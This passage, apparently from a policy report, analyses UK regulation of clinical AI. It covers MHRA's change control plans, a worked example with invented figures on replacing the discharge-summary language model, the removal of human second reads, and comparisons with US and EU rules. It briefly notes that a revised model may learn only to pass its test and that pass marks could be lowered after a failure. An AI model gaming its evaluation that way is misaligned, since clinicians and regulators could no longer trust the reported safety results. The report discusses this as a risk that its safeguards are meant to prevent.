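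Octopath also exposed a problem with using pathologists' counts as the standard for judging software. Workshop participants heard that the software found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and that chemical staining suggested many of the extra ones were genuine. If pathologists mark 100 cells and the software marks the same 100 plus 32 others, about a quarter of its detections count as false alarms, however many of the 32 are real. A manufacturer that tuned the software to meet a limit based on the pathologists' count might make it worse.

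The MHRA concludes that manufacturers should base their thresholds on clinical relevance. This advice is sound, but the Airlock did not produce a method for applying it, so two manufacturers could follow it and set very different thresholds.

### How a change control plan works

The most detailed example of a PCCP came from Safe Summarisation, NHS England's language-model tool for discharge summaries. Its plan covers changes to the instructions given to the model, the reference data, the underlying model, and the monitoring system. Each type of change has a defined trigger, required evidence, a red/amber/green status, and a person who must approve it.

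Suppose the team wants to replace the language model with a newer one. (The following limits and results are invented.)

1. The team classifies the change. A new model from the same family that works in a similar way might count as minor. A model from a different family, or one with a different way of reasoning, might count as major.
2. The plan identifies the aspects of performance that the change could affect, and the change cannot proceed until the team has checked them.
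3. The team runs both models on 1,000 past hospital stays, and clinicians check the automated scoring.
4. The team compares the results with limits it fixed in advance.

| Measure | Limit | Current model | New model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a serious hallucination | At most 10 in 1,000 | 6 | 2 | Pass |
| Statements that the patient's record supports | At least 98% | 98.4% | 99.1% | Pass |
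| Essential facts that the summary includes | At least 97% | 97.5% | 95.8% | Fail |

The new model invents less but leaves out more, perhaps because it writes shorter summaries. It fails one limit, so the plan blocks the change and patients keep getting summaries from the current model. A combined score might have allowed the change, since the new model is better on two of the three measures.

The team could now change the instructions so that the new model includes more detail. This further change would have to pass all three checks, because a longer summary has more room for hallucinations. The team should also test it on fresh cases, or it may only learn to pass the test. If the team instead decided to accept 95% completeness, it would have to revise the plan, which an approved body would already have assessed. Without this requirement, a manufacturer could lower the pass mark whenever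 a product failed.

If the new model passes, someone approves it and the team continues to monitor the same measures in routine use. A bad result can stop later changes, and a well-designed plan includes a way to restore the old version. MHRA considers PCCPs most effective when they are linked to surveillance in this way. NHS England used the Airlock to explore whether its Federated Data Platform, a shared system for health data, could support this monitoring.

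Small changes can still cause problems when they add up. If the plan allowed each update to leave out 1 percentage point more of the essential facts, five updates could reduce completeness from 97.5% to 92.5%, as with the successive margins in breast screening. A fixed limit like the 97% in the table prevents this. Features can also interact. Numan, which makes an AI assistant for people trying to lose weight, presented several features that seemed harmless separately, such as remembering a user's history and tailoring comments to their blood results. Workshop participants thought the combination looked more like a medical device than a wellness product. MHRA therefore suggests reviewing features together from time to time, as well as when each one is added.

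Changes to the monitoring system need particular care. If NHS England updated the summariser and the program that scores it at the same time, the recorded hallucination rate might fall only because the new program misses more hallucinations. Running both scoring programs on the same summaries would show how much of the fall came from the change in scoring.

Another difficulty is that some changes do not come from the manufacturer. Companies in the Airlock warned that the behaviour of a language model supplied by another firm can change without any single event that counts as an update. According to Burges Salmon, the government plans to explore "master files" and guidance on recording which outside models a product depends on. These could help a manufacturer show which models it uses, but it would still need to test whether their behaviour had changed.

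### When the model stays the same

DeepX also asked whether a PCCP could allow clinicians to phase out their confirmation of the software's results. This might leave the model, its operating threshold and its sensitivity unchanged, but on the figures that NICE's assessors used for DERM, removing the second read would raise the number of people sent home from 20 to 50 in every 1,000 with cancer.

MHRA therefore warns that such a change could alter a device's risk profile, its legal class and the assumptions behind its original assessment. It wants manufacturers to judge a change by its effect on the device's purpose, clinical role, users and level of autonomy, as well as on the software. A log that covered only new model versions would not record the reviewers' departure.

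Conversely, a technical change can be fairly routine. Panakeia makes PANProfiler, software that examines slides of bowel tissue. The company refined the training data and the model for version 1.1, which performed better than version 1.0 but had the same purpose, decision rules and risk class. Panakeia argued that existing rules could handle this change but are unclear about when an improvement is small enough to go ahead without a new assessment. Patients wait for a better product if manufacturers are too cautious, and a harmful change could escape scrutiny if they are not cautious enough.

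A PCCP is probably not the right tool for removing a human check. The summariser's team can test a new model on old cases before any patient is affected, and reverse the change if it fails. Old cases can show how many cancers the DeepX software would miss alone, but not how the photographers or GPs would behave once they knew that no dermatologist was checking. Errors also become harder to see once the check is removed, as they did with DERM, and a hospital may be unable to bring back reviewers who have moved to other work. Staged authorisation would suit this change better, particularly if the hospital kept a second read for a random sample of patients.

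### American and European rules

In the United States, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over change control plans in 2022, and a manufacturer with an authorised plan can make the listed changes without a new application. Mondaq notes this precedent for the Commission's recommendation. American law does not generally require a person to check an AI device's output. The FDA decides case by case, and it allowed IDx-DR to work without a clinician reading the images. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices recommends plans for monitoring performance, and the agency can make monitoring a condition of authorisation.

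In the EU, AI devices come under both medical-device law and the AI Act. Device law requires surveillance after sale and a new assessment of significant changes. The AI Act also requires that people can oversee high-risk systems effectively and that providers monitor those systems in use. Under the Act, if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not require a new assessment.

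The AI Act's duties for high-risk AI will apply later than planned, from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The later date is meant for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. It is still somewhat unclear which products count as high-risk. Arnold & Porter reports that the trade body MedTech Europe has raised concerns about devices that combine AI with fixed rules.

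Britain, the EU and the US set no general numerical limit on how many cases clinical AI may miss. In Britain, MHRA's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* explains that manufacturers must provide evidence that their product meets general "essential requirements" for its intended use. The EU's AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". In the US, the FDA required the manufacturers of IDx-DR's successors to report sensitivity but did not require it to reach 85%. In all three, the manufacturer normally proposes the number, and an assessor may challenge it.

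Regulators can set numerical limits, as the FDA has done for one type of continuous glucose monitor. Its rules specify how many readings must fall within a stated distance of the true blood glucose level, and the FDA applies the limit to the lower end of a confidence interval. Setting a limit is easier here because glucose has an accepted reference measurement and every monitor does much the same job. A regulator would find it harder to write one limit for all cancer software, but it could write one for a narrow task such as eye screening.

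### Objections to the British plan

Few of the organisations that published responses oppose monitoring. They are mostly concerned about who will do it and who will pay for mistakes.

Longer monitoring costs companies more. In its commentary *AI In Healthcare* (2026), the law firm Mills & Reeve expects developers to invest in systems for collecting and analysing evidence, in return for more flexible routes to market. The technology trade association techUK complained to the Commission about duplicated checks across the NHS and asked for one assessment to count everywhere. This makes sense for evidence about a model on its own, since twenty hospitals do not need to run the same test on the same images, but less sense for evidence about how hospitals use the model. The Epic sepsis model needed a different threshold at each hospital system, and a single national assessment could not have supplied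 them all.

Hospitals may also lack the staff to monitor their software. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the Commission, said in MHRA's announcement that "the real test" would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to do it. In the leukaemia laboratory's audit, re-reading 84 cases every six months, at 10.5 minutes each, takes about 29 hours a year. A hospital that ran a similar audit for each of 20 AI products would need almost 590 hours of expert time a year, about a third of a full-time post, and some products would need far larger samples. The government's planned "AI Readiness Toolbox" may help hospitals organise this work, but it will not add pathologists or radiologists.

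Liability is another weak point. The Commission's call for evidence attracted 761 responses, and between 77% and 88% of each group of respondents thought the legal framework was insufficient or had significant gaps, according to Mondaq. People who answer such calls are more likely than most to be dissatisfied, but the agreement between groups is still notable. Contracts can divide the cost of an error between a manufacturer and a hospital, but they do not establish which of them an injured patient should sue, or how much checking by a doctor counts as reasonable care. The Commission wants health departments to make sure patients can obtain redress, and the government has promised a working group on responsibilities.

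Human oversight may be harder to settle. Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England and the Commission's deputy chair, said patients want to know when AI is used and want it to support clinicians, not replace them. In workshops with 78 members of the public, the Health Foundation found that accuracy was their top priority and that human oversight was a critical condition for using AI. These wishes can conflict with staged authorisation if the final stage is autonomous use. The Commission's supporters could reply that a human check is worth keeping only while it catches errors. This is reasonable, but it requires hospitals to measure whether the check still catches errors before they remove it, and to tell patients when it has been removed.

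Staged authorisation also exposes the first patients to software that nobody has yet shown to be safe in practice. Supervision reduces the danger only if the supervisors notice the errors, and the experiments with radiologists and AI-trained doctors suggest that they will miss many. Patients in an ordinary clinical trial usually give consent and have an ethics committee to protect their interests. If the learner stage is part of routine care, patients could have neither safeguard unless the new rules require both.

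Still, without staged authorisation, more patients are often exposed to a new model with less supervision, as when hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic model before outsiders had tested it properly. Suppose a new model misses 10% of cases when its maker expected 5%. In a supervised stage with 200 cases, it would miss 20, and reviewers who caught 60% of those would leave 8 patients undiagnosed. If the NHS introduced the same model everywhere without review and discovered the fault after 10,000 cases, 1,000 patients would have gone home undiagnosed. Limiting the number to 8 requires someone to look for misses during the first stage and a rule, set before it starts, for when to stop.
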